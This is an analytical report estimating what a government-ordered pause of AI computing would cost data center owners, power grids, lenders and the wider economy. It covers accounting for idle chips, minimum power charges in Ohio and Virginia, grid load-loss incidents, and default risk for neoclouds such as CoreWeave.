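In early 2025, people in the industry expected the government to take over failing centers and hand them to more capable operators. It is less clear what became of individual sites, but a shortage seems to have replaced the glut. By November 2026, Chinese companies were struggling to get computing power, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a news item its publisher labels as machine-generated.

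At the low point of China's slump, an H100 there rented for about $1.70 an hour. The transaction index of October 2026 was about 60 percent higher. The two prices come from different markets, but they suggest that an owner who mothballed H100s in early 2025 could have restarted them at a higher rent, though without the income missed in between. In a worldwide pause, unlike in China's slump, demand for computing would remain but owners would be unable to serve it.

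### How owners would account for idle machines

Owners would normally have to keep depreciating idle machines. Under IAS 16, the international standard for property and equipment, depreciation does not stop when an asset becomes idle, unless it is already fully depreciated. However, companies that base depreciation on use may charge nothing while a machine produces nothing. Under the US standard, ASC 360, an owner may not treat a temporarily idle asset as abandoned, so depreciation generally continues. The example site would report straight-line charges of $9.3 billion over two years, with no computing revenue to offset them.

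A pause could also force an earlier write-down through an impairment test, which compares an asset's value in the accounts (its book value) with what it can still earn. US companies add up the undiscounted cash they expect from using and eventually selling the equipment. If the total is below the book value, they write the equipment down to its fair value, which is what a buyer would pay for it. International rules use discounted cash flows, so an asset can fail the test sooner.

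Suppose the example site's equipment is new when a two-year pause begins and d is 0.3. If the accelerators would have earned $3 an hour at the start, they would bring in about $15 billion in the four years after the pause, before running costs. That is well below their book value of $28 billion, so a US owner would have to write them down. At $9.52 an hour they would bring in about $48 billion, and the owner would probably avoid a write-down. The threshold for avoiding one is around $5.50 an hour, or somewhat more after running costs.

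The result also depends on which assets a company tests together. Rajgopal notes that the US test usually applies to groups of assets rather than single chips. A company that uses its accelerators to support a profitable advertising business might be able to count some of that business's income. A neocloud has little income except rent, so it is more likely to report a loss, which could breach the terms of its loans.

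Fair value would be hard to measure during a pause. The market for used AI chips is already thin, and few buyers would pay much for a machine they could not run for two years. A US company that failed the impairment test might therefore have to record a very large loss. If the machines recovered their value after the restart, US rules would not let the company reverse the write-down, although international rules might allow it.

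## What happens to power contracts and the grid?

An idle data center uses little electricity, and most of the example site's electricity bill would stop during a pause. But a data center's owner may have promised to pay for power lines and power plants for another ten or twenty years. The local grid would also lose a customer that uses as much power as a city, which grid operators could manage if they had days to prepare.

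### Three ways to buy power

Most data centers buy power from the grid under a tariff, a set of prices and rules that a regulator approves. A large customer's bill has two main parts. The energy charge depends on how many megawatt-hours the customer uses, so it almost disappears when computing stops. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest use, in kilowatts, and covers the cost of lines and plants large enough to meet it. Many recent tariffs set a minimum demand charge, which the customer owes even when its machines are off.

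A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output at an agreed price. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. The plant keeps producing while the data center is idle, so the buyer usually has to keep paying, though it can resell the power. Some agreements are purely financial, with one side paying the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price, so idling the data center doesn't change what either side owes.

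Reselling the power may not recover its cost. Suppose the example site's owner had agreed to buy 500 megawatts around the clock at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the market price were $60, the owner would lose about $88 million a year. If the pause pushed the price down to $40, the loss would double.

An owner that generates power on site stops buying most of its fuel when it idles the data center. Running at 80 percent of full load, the example site would use about $224 million of gas a year, assuming gas costs $4 per million British thermal units and the turbines need 8 million of those units per megawatt-hour. The owner would still owe payments on the turbines and usually a fee for reserved pipeline capacity. It could sell power to the grid if its connection agreement allowed exports.

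### Minimum charges in Ohio and Virginia

In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for new or expanded data centers above 25 megawatts (PUCO, 2025). Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the smallest of these sites pay for at least 60 percent of the capacity they reserve. The minimum share rises with size and reaches a maximum of 85 percent at about 117 megawatts. This minimum would stay in place during a long pause, though the tariff's other minimum, which is based on the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months, would fall.

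The rule's formula is in kilowatts, so the rule covers delivery capacity, although AEP, the utility's parent company, describes it as a requirement to pay for 85 percent of the energy a customer has signed up to use. Ohio customers can buy the electricity itself from competing suppliers, whose contracts may have their own minimums.

The Ohio contract allows a site up to four years to grow to full size and then runs for at least eight more, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer that leaves early owes three years of minimum charges. POWER Magazine says the earliest exit is five years after the growth period, but Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* says it is after the full eight. Either way, an owner whose site had just opened when a pause began could not pay to leave the contract during the pause. Older sites are exempt from the full terms, according to JD Supra's *Regulating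 the Surge*, and AEP Ohio's previous tariff had a lower minimum of 65 percent.

In Virginia, Dominion Energy's new rate class for large customers, GS-5, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires 14-year contracts from customers that need at least 25 megawatts and use, on average, at least 75 percent of their maximum, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*. Customers must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60 percent of their contracted generating capacity, according to WYDaily (2025). Dominion owns power plants as well as wires, so an idle customer has to help pay for both.

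Owners may face more charges. In 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarizes their proposals. New England's would add an exit fee. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, would spread at most $25 million of the upgrade costs for a site like the example across its region, and the owner would owe the rest for up to 40 years.

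### The example site's electricity bill

The example site would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year at an average of 80 percent of full load. The calculation below applies Ohio's minimum to a reserved capacity of 1 gigawatt. It assumes that energy costs $60 per megawatt-hour, that delivery costs $8 per kilowatt a month, and that the site drew its full gigawatt at some point in every month before the pause.

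| Cost per year | Running | Cold idle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $420 million | $3 million |
| Billed capacity | 1,000 megawatts | 850 megawatts |
| Demand charge | $96 million | $82 million |
| Total | $516 million | About $84 million |

Idling would cut the bill by about five-sixths. Each dollar added to the monthly delivery rate would add about $10 million a year to the idle site's bill. Over a two-year pause, the minimum charges would total $163 million, compared with an exit fee of $245 million. An owner who expected the pause to end on time would do better to keep paying the minimum charges, which would also preserve the site's reserved capacity.

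The fixed charge would be higher under Virginia's terms. If Dominion charged the same $8 for delivery and $10 for generating capacity, the idle site would owe about $154 million a year.

### Would a government order excuse the buyer?

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. These clauses often list government orders, so a data center owner could argue that a mandatory pause qualifies. But an order to stop computing does not prevent the owner from paying for electricity, or in most cases from taking delivery and reselling it.

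Power contracts often address this argument. The standard US agreement published by the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, does not excuse a buyer because it can't use or resell the power economically. A buyer under those terms would probably have to keep paying during a pause. It would have a stronger case for not paying if the government also cut off the site's grid connection and the contract required delivery at that site.

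Courts have sometimes excused payments when a government closed a business. In 2020 a bankruptcy court in Illinois reduced a restaurant's rent because a public health order had banned indoor dining and the lease's force majeure clause covered government orders. The restaurant still owed rent for the part of the building it could use. An idle data center would still need some power for security and climate control, so even a favorable ruling might only reduce the charge.

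A change-in-law clause may let the parties renegotiate the price or end the agreement when new legal requirements change the cost of a contract. But many of these clauses protect the plant's owner against new taxes or environmental rules and do little for a buyer who no longer needs the power. Contracts signed after a pause became a serious possibility would probably include terms for one.

The parties have less room to argue over a tariff because the regulator has approved its terms. AEP says Ohio's exit fee applies to a customer that is "unable to meet the obligations" of its contract, which could include one that a government had shut down. Regulators could suspend the minimum charges during a pause, but someone else would then have to cover the utility's continuing costs.

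### What happens when load disappears at once

At every moment, power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators speed up slightly, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or trigger safety systems that disconnect other equipment.

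On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load dropped off the grid in northern Virginia. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, traces the loss to the failure of a protective device on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

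Some data centers count such disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until staff reconnect them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third disturbance and did not return for hours. According to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, the load came from about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 megawatts. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators disconnected equipment that had been supporting the voltage.

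A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. After a line in the same region failed, about 3,800 megawatts of load switched to backup power. It was the largest such loss to date for PJM, which operates the grid that includes Virginia. The first data centers to switch raised the voltage, which caused a second group to switch. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and the load returned within 30 minutes, according to Wharton's report to PJM's operating committee, *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

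The two events give a rough idea of what a sudden pause could do. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites, according to PJM (2026). If all of them disconnected at once and frequency rose in proportion to the lost load, it would reach about 60.25 to 60.3 hertz, below the 60.5 hertz at which generators on the eastern grid should be able to keep running. The local rise in voltage would be more dangerous because so many of the sites are close together, and when one group disconnects, it can cause the next to disconnect.

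### The reliability rules that followed

NERC issued its highest alert about data centers in May 2026. It had examined about 33 gigawatts of operating data centers and found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. On July 16, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year.

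The first reliability standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to an October report (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). This first phase mainly covers connection requirements and the data utilities need to model the sites. Ride-through requirements, which specify the disturbances a site must tolerate without disconnecting, should follow in 2027.

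PJM has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules sooner, from January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. According to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026), Texas began putting mandatory rules into effect in September 2026. These rules are meant to keep computers connected through a brief fault, which would make an accidental mass shutdown less likely. But a government-ordered pause also needs limits on how quickly sites reduce their load, which PJM is still developing.

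### Shutting down in stages

A planned shutdown is much easier for the grid. The example site could reduce its load by 100 megawatts an hour and finish in ten hours. If all of PJM's large computing sites, which total 10 gigawatts, shut down over ten days, demand on its grid would fall by an average of 1 gigawatt a day. PJM's total demand routinely rises and falls by tens of gigawatts in a day.

Grid operators would use the notice to schedule fewer power plants and adjust voltage-control equipment, and some of that work would continue throughout the pause. Lines built for heavily loaded data centers can push voltage too high when they carry little power, especially on mild nights, so utilities might need to install more equipment to lower it.

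The remote lock in Buterin's soft pause could cause a sudden loss of load even if nobody cut the power, because all the chips could stop when their shared authorization expired. Load at the example site would fall from 1,000 megawatts to the roughly 200 needed for warm idle, and the same would happen at every other site on the grid. Designers could prevent this by making chips slow down over several hours or by giving sites different expiry times. Grid operators would need to know those times in advance.

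### Who gains and who loses

Idling AI data centers would have a small effect on world electricity demand. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. That includes ordinary websites and business software, which would keep running during a pause on AI computing. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 very large US data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). That is around 2 percent of US electricity.

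The local effect could be much larger because companies build data centers close together. By the agency's figures, data centers use about a fifth of the electricity in Ireland and about a quarter in Virginia. Dominion estimates that data center load equals 27 percent of its previous record peak, according to Wharton's presentation. Ireland and Virginia also host many ordinary internet services, so idling only the AI machines would remove a smaller share of demand than these figures.

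Most electricity buyers near the idle sites would benefit. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand generally sets the wholesale price, so lower demand reduces what buyers pay for all their power. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators* reports that PJM faces a shortfall of about 6.8 gigawatts and that the shortage has sharply raised bills in a region of 67 million people. Idling about two-thirds of PJM's large computing load would free roughly that much capacity. Households might wait a year or more for the full benefit, because PJM buys generating capacity in advance and many retail prices change slowly.

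Power plant owners would lose revenue. A nuclear plant's running costs barely change when electricity prices fall, so if prices fell by $20 per megawatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would earn about $160 million less a year. A gas plant can stop burning fuel when prices fall. Plants with long-term contracts would be safer as long as the buyer could pay, but a plant being built without a contract, in expectation of data center demand, might have to refinance or stop construction. In countries that import much of their fuel, such as Japan, using less gas would improve the trade balance.

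Households could end up paying for unused lines and substations. Suppose a utility had spent $500 million on upgrades for the example site and needed to recover 10 percent of that, or $50 million, each year. The owner's minimum charges would normally help cover this. If the owner stopped paying and a million households made up the whole amount, each would pay about $50 a year. Columbia Law School raises the same risk for data centers that close permanently.

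Ohio requires collateral from customers with weaker finances for this reason. Its regulator, quoted by the power research institute EPRI, wrote that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. A pause is an extreme case. When one company fails, another may take over its site, but during a pause every data center company could be short of money at once. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, wanted 20-year contracts and thinks Dominion's 14-year terms offer other customers only some protection.

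### Keeping the grid connection

An owner that kept paying the minimum charges would have a good claim to its reserved capacity when the pause ended. Giving up some of that capacity would save little. AEP Ohio may let a customer transfer up to 25 percent of its capacity to another data center instead of paying some or all of the exit fee, but during a general pause no other data center would need it.

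New rules could make the claim less secure. PJM's November proposal would put every customer of 50 megawatts or more on a registry with a baseline for its current service, and PJM would have to study any increase above that baseline. If the example site's baseline fell to its idle load of 5 megawatts, the owner might have to apply for the other 995 megawatts and wait a year for the study. A pause law could prevent this by freezing each site's baseline at its pre-shutdown level.

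Utilities would face pressure to let factories or new housing use the idle capacity. They could offer it temporarily under the interruptible services in PJM's proposal, which require customers to cut their use within five minutes of being told to. The data centers could use the same services when they restarted, if power plants had closed in the meantime and there was not enough generation for everyone.

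Restarting data centers needs as much planning as shutting them down. NERC's review of the 2024 event recommends that utilities limit reconnection speed in their agreements with large customers. If the example site switched on 160 racks each working day, it would add about 25 megawatts a day, which is slow enough for almost any grid, and reach full load in eight weeks. If sites totaling 10 gigawatts in one region restarted on that schedule, they would add about 250 megawatts a day, and the grid operator would need about 10 gigawatts of generation ready within two months.

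The first large training jobs would be harder for the grid to handle, because thousands of accelerators can start or stop together and change a site's load by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Grid operators could require each site to begin with smaller jobs and increase their size only after measurements showed that local voltage remained steady.

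## Who owes money on idle data centers, and when would they default?

The example site's minimum power charge of $82 million a year would be small next to its owner's debt payments. An owner that had borrowed 70 percent of the $40 billion cost at 8 percent would owe $2.2 billion a year in interest, and a pause would stop the rent that normally covers it. A neocloud could default on some of its loans within about three months, while the largest technology companies could probably keep paying for years.

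### Where the money comes from

The largest technology companies pay for data centers with profits and bonds. Their bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including its income from advertising or software, so repayment does not depend on any one site. Hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest clouds, had borrowed $296 billion in 2026 by early November, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

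A company can also set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to own and finance one project. Meta did this in October 2025 for Hyperion, its huge site in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of the new company, and Meta kept 20 percent. The new company owns the site and rents it to Meta for a first term of only four years, with options to renew. If Meta leaves and the site has lost too much value, Meta owes the investors a capped payment. A two-year pause could use up half of that first term.

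Neoclouds often borrow against their AI chips. A subsidiary takes out a loan to buy chips for a particular customer and repays it from the customer's fees. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips and the contract. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion this way in March 2026, backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, shows that the parent company guaranteed the loan only against specified "bad acts". In most other cases the lenders could not pursue the rest of CoreWeave.

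Later, in May, CoreWeave borrowed up to $3.1 billion at 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, twice the margin on the Meta-backed loan, and the parent company guaranteed all of it, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A $2.6 billion loan in August runs for about five years, longer than the customer contracts behind it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Those lenders are relying on CoreWeave to find new customers before the loan matures, which it could not do during a pause.

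Landlords can also borrow through securitization, which means pooling the rent from several buildings and selling bonds that the rent repays. Holders of the safest bonds are repaid first. Private credit funds lend directly to companies, mostly with money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy investors. Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the lead investor in CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on it.

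### When the laboratory stops paying

If a government ordered every registered site to stop, an AI laboratory renting accelerators from a neocloud at one of those sites would stop paying, but it might not be in default. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI lets CoreWeave suspend service to obey a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. OpenAI then owes no fees for the suspended service until it resumes, unless OpenAI's own breach was the sole cause of the suspension. Under those terms, CoreWeave would bear the loss first.

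Other contracts may be take-or-pay, which would leave more of the loss with the laboratory. If the government ordered laboratories to stop training but did not order cloud companies to suspend service, CoreWeave could argue that the machines were still available and the fees still due.

The neocloud would still owe rent on the building. Many long commercial leases contain a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which requires the tenant to pay whatever happens to its business. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 CoreWeave had $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases due to start by 2028. A landlord could evict a tenant that stopped paying, but during a pause the landlord would struggle to find another one and would still have to pay its own lenders.

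Tenants can leave more easily before a site is finished. Some contracts let them cancel if the site is late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a British neocloud, if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. A pause that also halted construction could lead many tenants to cancel, unless a law extended the deadlines.

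### How quickly a loan could default

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the $3.1 billion loan gives the borrowing subsidiary little time to fix a default. The table lists the main events that count as a default and the time allowed to fix each one.

| Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Missed interest payment | Three business days |
| Cash reserve below the required level | 15 business days to add money |
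| Income too low relative to debt payments | Checked monthly |
| Customer contract or data center lease suspended | 90 days to replace it with a comparable one |
| Customer contract or data center lease ended early | Only the time the contract itself allows |

The agreement also gives the borrower a separate right to remedy missed payments and low income. In such loans, the parent company usually does this by putting in cash.

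The income test uses the debt-service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after running costs divided by the interest and principal due. CoreWeave's subsidiary must keep this ratio at 1.35 or higher over the latest three months. One month without income would cut the ratio by a third, and two months would cut it by two thirds. The subsidiary would therefore pass after one idle month only if its ratio had been at least 2.03 before the pause, and after two only if it had been at least 4.05. Customers' payments on earlier bills might delay a failure by a few weeks.

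The Meta-backed loan has a lower limit of 1.15, so it would pass its test after one idle month if c had been at least 1.73. The test may not begin until the summer of 2027.

A neocloud's lawyers could argue that a government order had suspended the service but not the contract, so the 90-day deadline did not apply. Even then, the subsidiary would still have to pay interest. If the deadline did apply, the subsidiary would have to replace the contract while every possible customer was under the same order.

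After a default, a large enough group of the lenders can demand full repayment and take the chips. If they demand repayment in the loan's first three years, they can also charge a premium for repaying early. Many loans, including the March and May loans, have a cross-default clause, which makes a default on one debt count as a default on another. A lender that would have been willing to wait might then demand its money too, for fear that others would collect first.

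### Losses for insurers and pension funds

Lenders would have good reason not to seize the machines during a pause, because hardly anyone would buy them. Suppose they had lent 70 percent of the cost of the example site's computing equipment, or $19.6 billion, and received no payments for two years. With interest at 8 percent, they would be owed about $22.9 billion. If rents fell by 26 percent a year, as in the middle case of the earlier model, the equipment would be worth about $13 billion when the pause ended. The lenders would lose about $10 billion if the owner had no other money to pay them.

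If chip design and production also stopped, the equipment might keep most of its $28 billion value, and the lenders could eventually recover everything. They would therefore be more willing to extend their loans if they expected the pause to end on time without a large supply of new chips soon after.

The lenders' own investors might not let them wait. Insurers buy long-term loans to fund future payments to policyholders. Regulators generally require them to hold more capital against riskier loans, so if a rating agency downgraded a chip-backed loan, an insurer might have to raise capital or sell the loan at a loss. CoreWeave's May agreement requires rating agencies to be approved by the association of US insurance regulators, which suggests the lenders expected insurers to hold some of the debt.

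A pension fund that had invested through a private credit fund might be unable to withdraw its money for several years. In a traditional pension plan, the employer would have to make up any loss, while savers with individual retirement accounts would bear it themselves. A fund with loans to many industries could absorb the failure of one data center, but a pause would threaten all of its data center loans at once.

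### CoreWeave and SB Energy in late 2026

Some companies were already having trouble borrowing before any government had ordered a pause. CoreWeave had $25 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Its debt then rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $66.2 billion at the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is CRWV Stock Rising Overnight?* (2026). The company invested $14.5 billion that quarter, so new construction alone does not explain the increase. The September total may include leases that the March figure left out.

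In mid-October, CoreWeave's shares fell 16 percent in one day, and the yields on its bonds due in 2031 and 2032 reached nearly 15 percent, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price and holds it until it matures. A yield that high means investors doubt the company will repay in full.

CoreWeave's results in November briefly reassured investors. Quarterly revenue had grown 168 percent to $3.66 billion, although the company lost $709 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. Intrator, the chief executive, said the company would not borrow without collateral at current yields and did not need to. But by November 25 the 2031 bonds had fallen to 74 cents on the dollar, for a yield of 17.9 percent, and the shares were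 below their 2025 offering price of $40, according to Investing.com's *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026).

Investors can insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. In early November, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 11.6 percent of the insured amount each year, compared with about 3 percent for Oracle and 1.4 percent for Nvidia. If lenders recover 40 percent after a default, a common assumption, CoreWeave's price implies around an 18 percent chance of default each year. Investors' estimate was probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

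CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply when it had a financially strong customer. In early December it raised $4.35 billion at only about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, while its bonds yielded close to 18 percent. The loan was secured by Nvidia chips used for a Meta contract, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* (2026), a German investment site's report. The lenders were relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay, which would protect them much less in a pause if Meta's contract, like OpenAI's, cancels fees during a government suspension.

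SB Energy, a data center developer that SoftBank controls, had not completed a single data center by October. It needed $174 billion to fulfill contracts that could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI, and had delayed its plan to sell shares to the public, Hindustan Times reported. It lost $3.21 billion in the first half of the year, according to *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026). The loss looks worse than it was because most of it came from a rise in the estimated value of share rights that SB Energy had given OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*.

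OpenAI is SB Energy's main future tenant and one of its investors. SB Energy told prospective shareholders that it was "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for SB Energy's Ohio site, which OpenAI would rent for 20 years. *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026) describes this as a residual-value guarantee, which generally pays out if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount at a set time. A pause could require Nvidia to pay at the same time as its chip sales collapsed.

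### The yearly cost at the example site

The next table shows the estimated cost of a year of idling to the example site's owner. It spreads the cost of the computing equipment over five years and the cost of the building and power plant over 20. The smaller items come from the earlier estimates for cold idle with good care, and the restart cost assumes a two-year pause.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
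|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing equipment | $28 billion over five years | $5.6 billion |
| Depreciation of building, power and cooling plant | $12 billion over 20 years | $0.6 billion |
| Interest | 70 percent debt at 8 percent | $2.24 billion |
| Power | Minimum charge and idle load | $84 million |
| Restart and repairs | $151 million over two years | $76 million |
| Insurance | 0.25 percent of the equipment's cost | $70 million |
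| Staff | 100 retained employees at $200,000 | $20 million |
| Total | | About $8.7 billion |

Depreciation and interest, together called the capital charge, make up 97 percent of the total, so better maintenance or cheaper guards would hardly change it. A six-year equipment life would cut the total by about $0.9 billion. The table leaves out any return on the owner's own $12 billion, which would add $1.4 billion a year at 12 percent.

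Depreciation is not a cash payment, so the owner would not have to find all of this money during the pause. But lenders usually want their principal back while the equipment still has value. If the owner had to repay the equipment's $19.6 billion share of the debt in equal amounts over five years, principal payments would be $3.9 billion a year. With interest and the smaller items, the owner would need about $6.4 billion in cash in the first year, which is a better guide to when it would default than the total that includes depreciation.

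Adding lost revenue to the capital charge would count the same loss twice. Suppose the example site would have earned $9 billion in a year after running costs and used $8.4 billion of it to cover the capital charge. Idling would cost the owner $9 billion, which already includes the $8.4 billion, plus the small cost of looking after the site. Adding the $15 billion two-year loss from the earlier rent model would also double-count, because that figure is another way to value the lost use of the equipment.

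### Why delaying a new site costs less

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt data center over 12 years. They found that opening it a year late in the United States would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's total value. Ten such sites would lose $5.5 billion, a little under two-thirds of the example site's yearly cost. The researchers call their results tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

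A site that opens a year late still collects most of its revenue, but a year later. By the paper's figures, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, or about $2.4 billion a year. The $550 million cost of delay is less than a quarter of that annual revenue.

A developer can also postpone much of its spending. Chips usually arrive last, so a delay in construction may tie up little money, and the developer might be able to order newer chips. The owner of an idle site has already paid for its chips, and they may become obsolete before it can use them again. It also has customers, staff and debt payments that a developer may not have yet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect delays to become more expensive if developers commit to chip deliveries further in advance, because chips could then sit in warehouses until the sites have power.

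Part of the harm described in the Carnegie paper comes from losing ground to rivals, which would not happen in a worldwide pause. But at the paper's revenue figure, a gigawatt of capacity would earn almost $24 billion a year before running costs. If the example site earned that much, idling it would cost its owner far more than $8.7 billion a year.

### Which owners would last longest?

Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would probably last longest, because they have large businesses that do not depend on selling AI. But the hyperscalers as a group were already spending more on investment than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. A pause would let them cut most of that spending, except what they had already promised suppliers. Oracle would be more exposed because it has more debt than CoreWeave, although it also earns much more.

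The AI laboratories have large savings but would lose nearly all their revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If it had to pay for these commitments evenly over four years, it would owe almost $190 billion a year, and $130 billion in cash would last about eight months. If its contracts excused it from these payments during a two-year pause, the $130 billion would cover $65 billion a year of other costs.

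OpenAI might find it hard to raise more money. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, around 20 percent below its internal target. It was seeking $20 billion from investors, after earlier planning to raise at least $30 billion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Anthropic was in a stronger position after raising $81 billion in its public offering.

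A landlord that rents to Meta under a hell-or-high-water lease might receive every payment, while one that rents to a neocloud could lose its income in the first few months. Developers with unfinished buildings would be worse off, because they would owe money to builders and lenders before any tenant had to pay rent.

Neoclouds would fail first. CoreWeave had just over $4 billion in cash at the end of September and about $10.6 billion of debt due within a year. Its cash would cover about four and a half months of those repayments if it spent nothing on interest, rent or staff. Management expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments over the next three months, but customers would be unlikely to prepay for machines they could not use. Even with its data centers running, CoreWeave expected to pay $860 million to $940 million in interest for the quarter, about four times its adjusted operating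 income, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), another German investment report.

The last column below is a rough judgment based on these figures and assumes that no government helps the owners or suspends their debts.

| Owner | Money available during a pause | Likely time before default |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich technology companies | Advertising, software and other sales | More than two years |
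| AI laboratories | Money already raised from investors | Eight months to more than two years |
| Landlords | Rent from tenants that can still pay | A few months after the main tenant stops paying |
| Neoclouds | Small cash reserves | One to three months on chip-backed loans |

### Warnings about financial stability

Central banks have worried more about a fall in AI company values than about a government-ordered pause. The Bank of England reported in December 2025 that, by industry estimates, AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the largest companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt. It warned that if asset prices fell, losses could spread through the growing links between AI companies and credit markets. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund named a reassessment of expectations about AI as one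 of the main risks to world growth.

A pause would spread losses through the same loans, and stronger companies couldn't use a failed company's machines until the pause ended. But lenders would have more reason to wait than after a collapse in demand. Suspending loan tests and repayments during the pause would prevent many of the early defaults, although interest would keep adding to the debt.

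## What would a pause cost the wider economy?

A one-year pause might cost the United States between $210 billion and $1.4 trillion, or roughly 0.7 to 4.5 percent of a year's output. The range is wide mainly because the value of AI services to their users is hard to estimate. The estimate covers losses from halted AI services, halted data center construction, and lower share prices.

### Lost output and moved money

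Suppose a law firm uses an AI model to review contracts. During a pause, the firm would review fewer contracts or spend more hours on each, which is a real loss of output. It would also stop paying for the model, but the AI company would lose the same amount, so the economy as a whole would gain nothing from that saving. Because the machines already exist, switching them off would save little apart from electricity, so the economy would lose nearly all the value of the service.

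Most of the example site's yearly loss of $8.7 billion is already included in this value, because customers' payments would have covered it. Adding the owners' losses to the users' losses would therefore count much of the damage twice.

When companies stop building data centers, output stays lower for as long as the builders and factories are idle. The money that would have paid them still exists, and its owners can spend or lend it elsewhere.

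A fall in share prices reduces output only if shareholders who feel poorer spend less, or if companies find it harder to raise money. If a share drops from $100 to $80, its owner is $20 poorer, but the next buyer pays $20 less, and the company has the same buildings and staff as before.

### What users would lose

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimated American "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI. That was less than 1 percent of the US economy. The estimate covers the whole AI sector, so services to users may be only part of it.

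The same economists estimate that this AI economy is growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. The adjustment counts how much more AI work a dollar buys than it did a year earlier. Ordinary GDP statistics miss most of that improvement, which is one reason spending is a poor guide to what users would lose.

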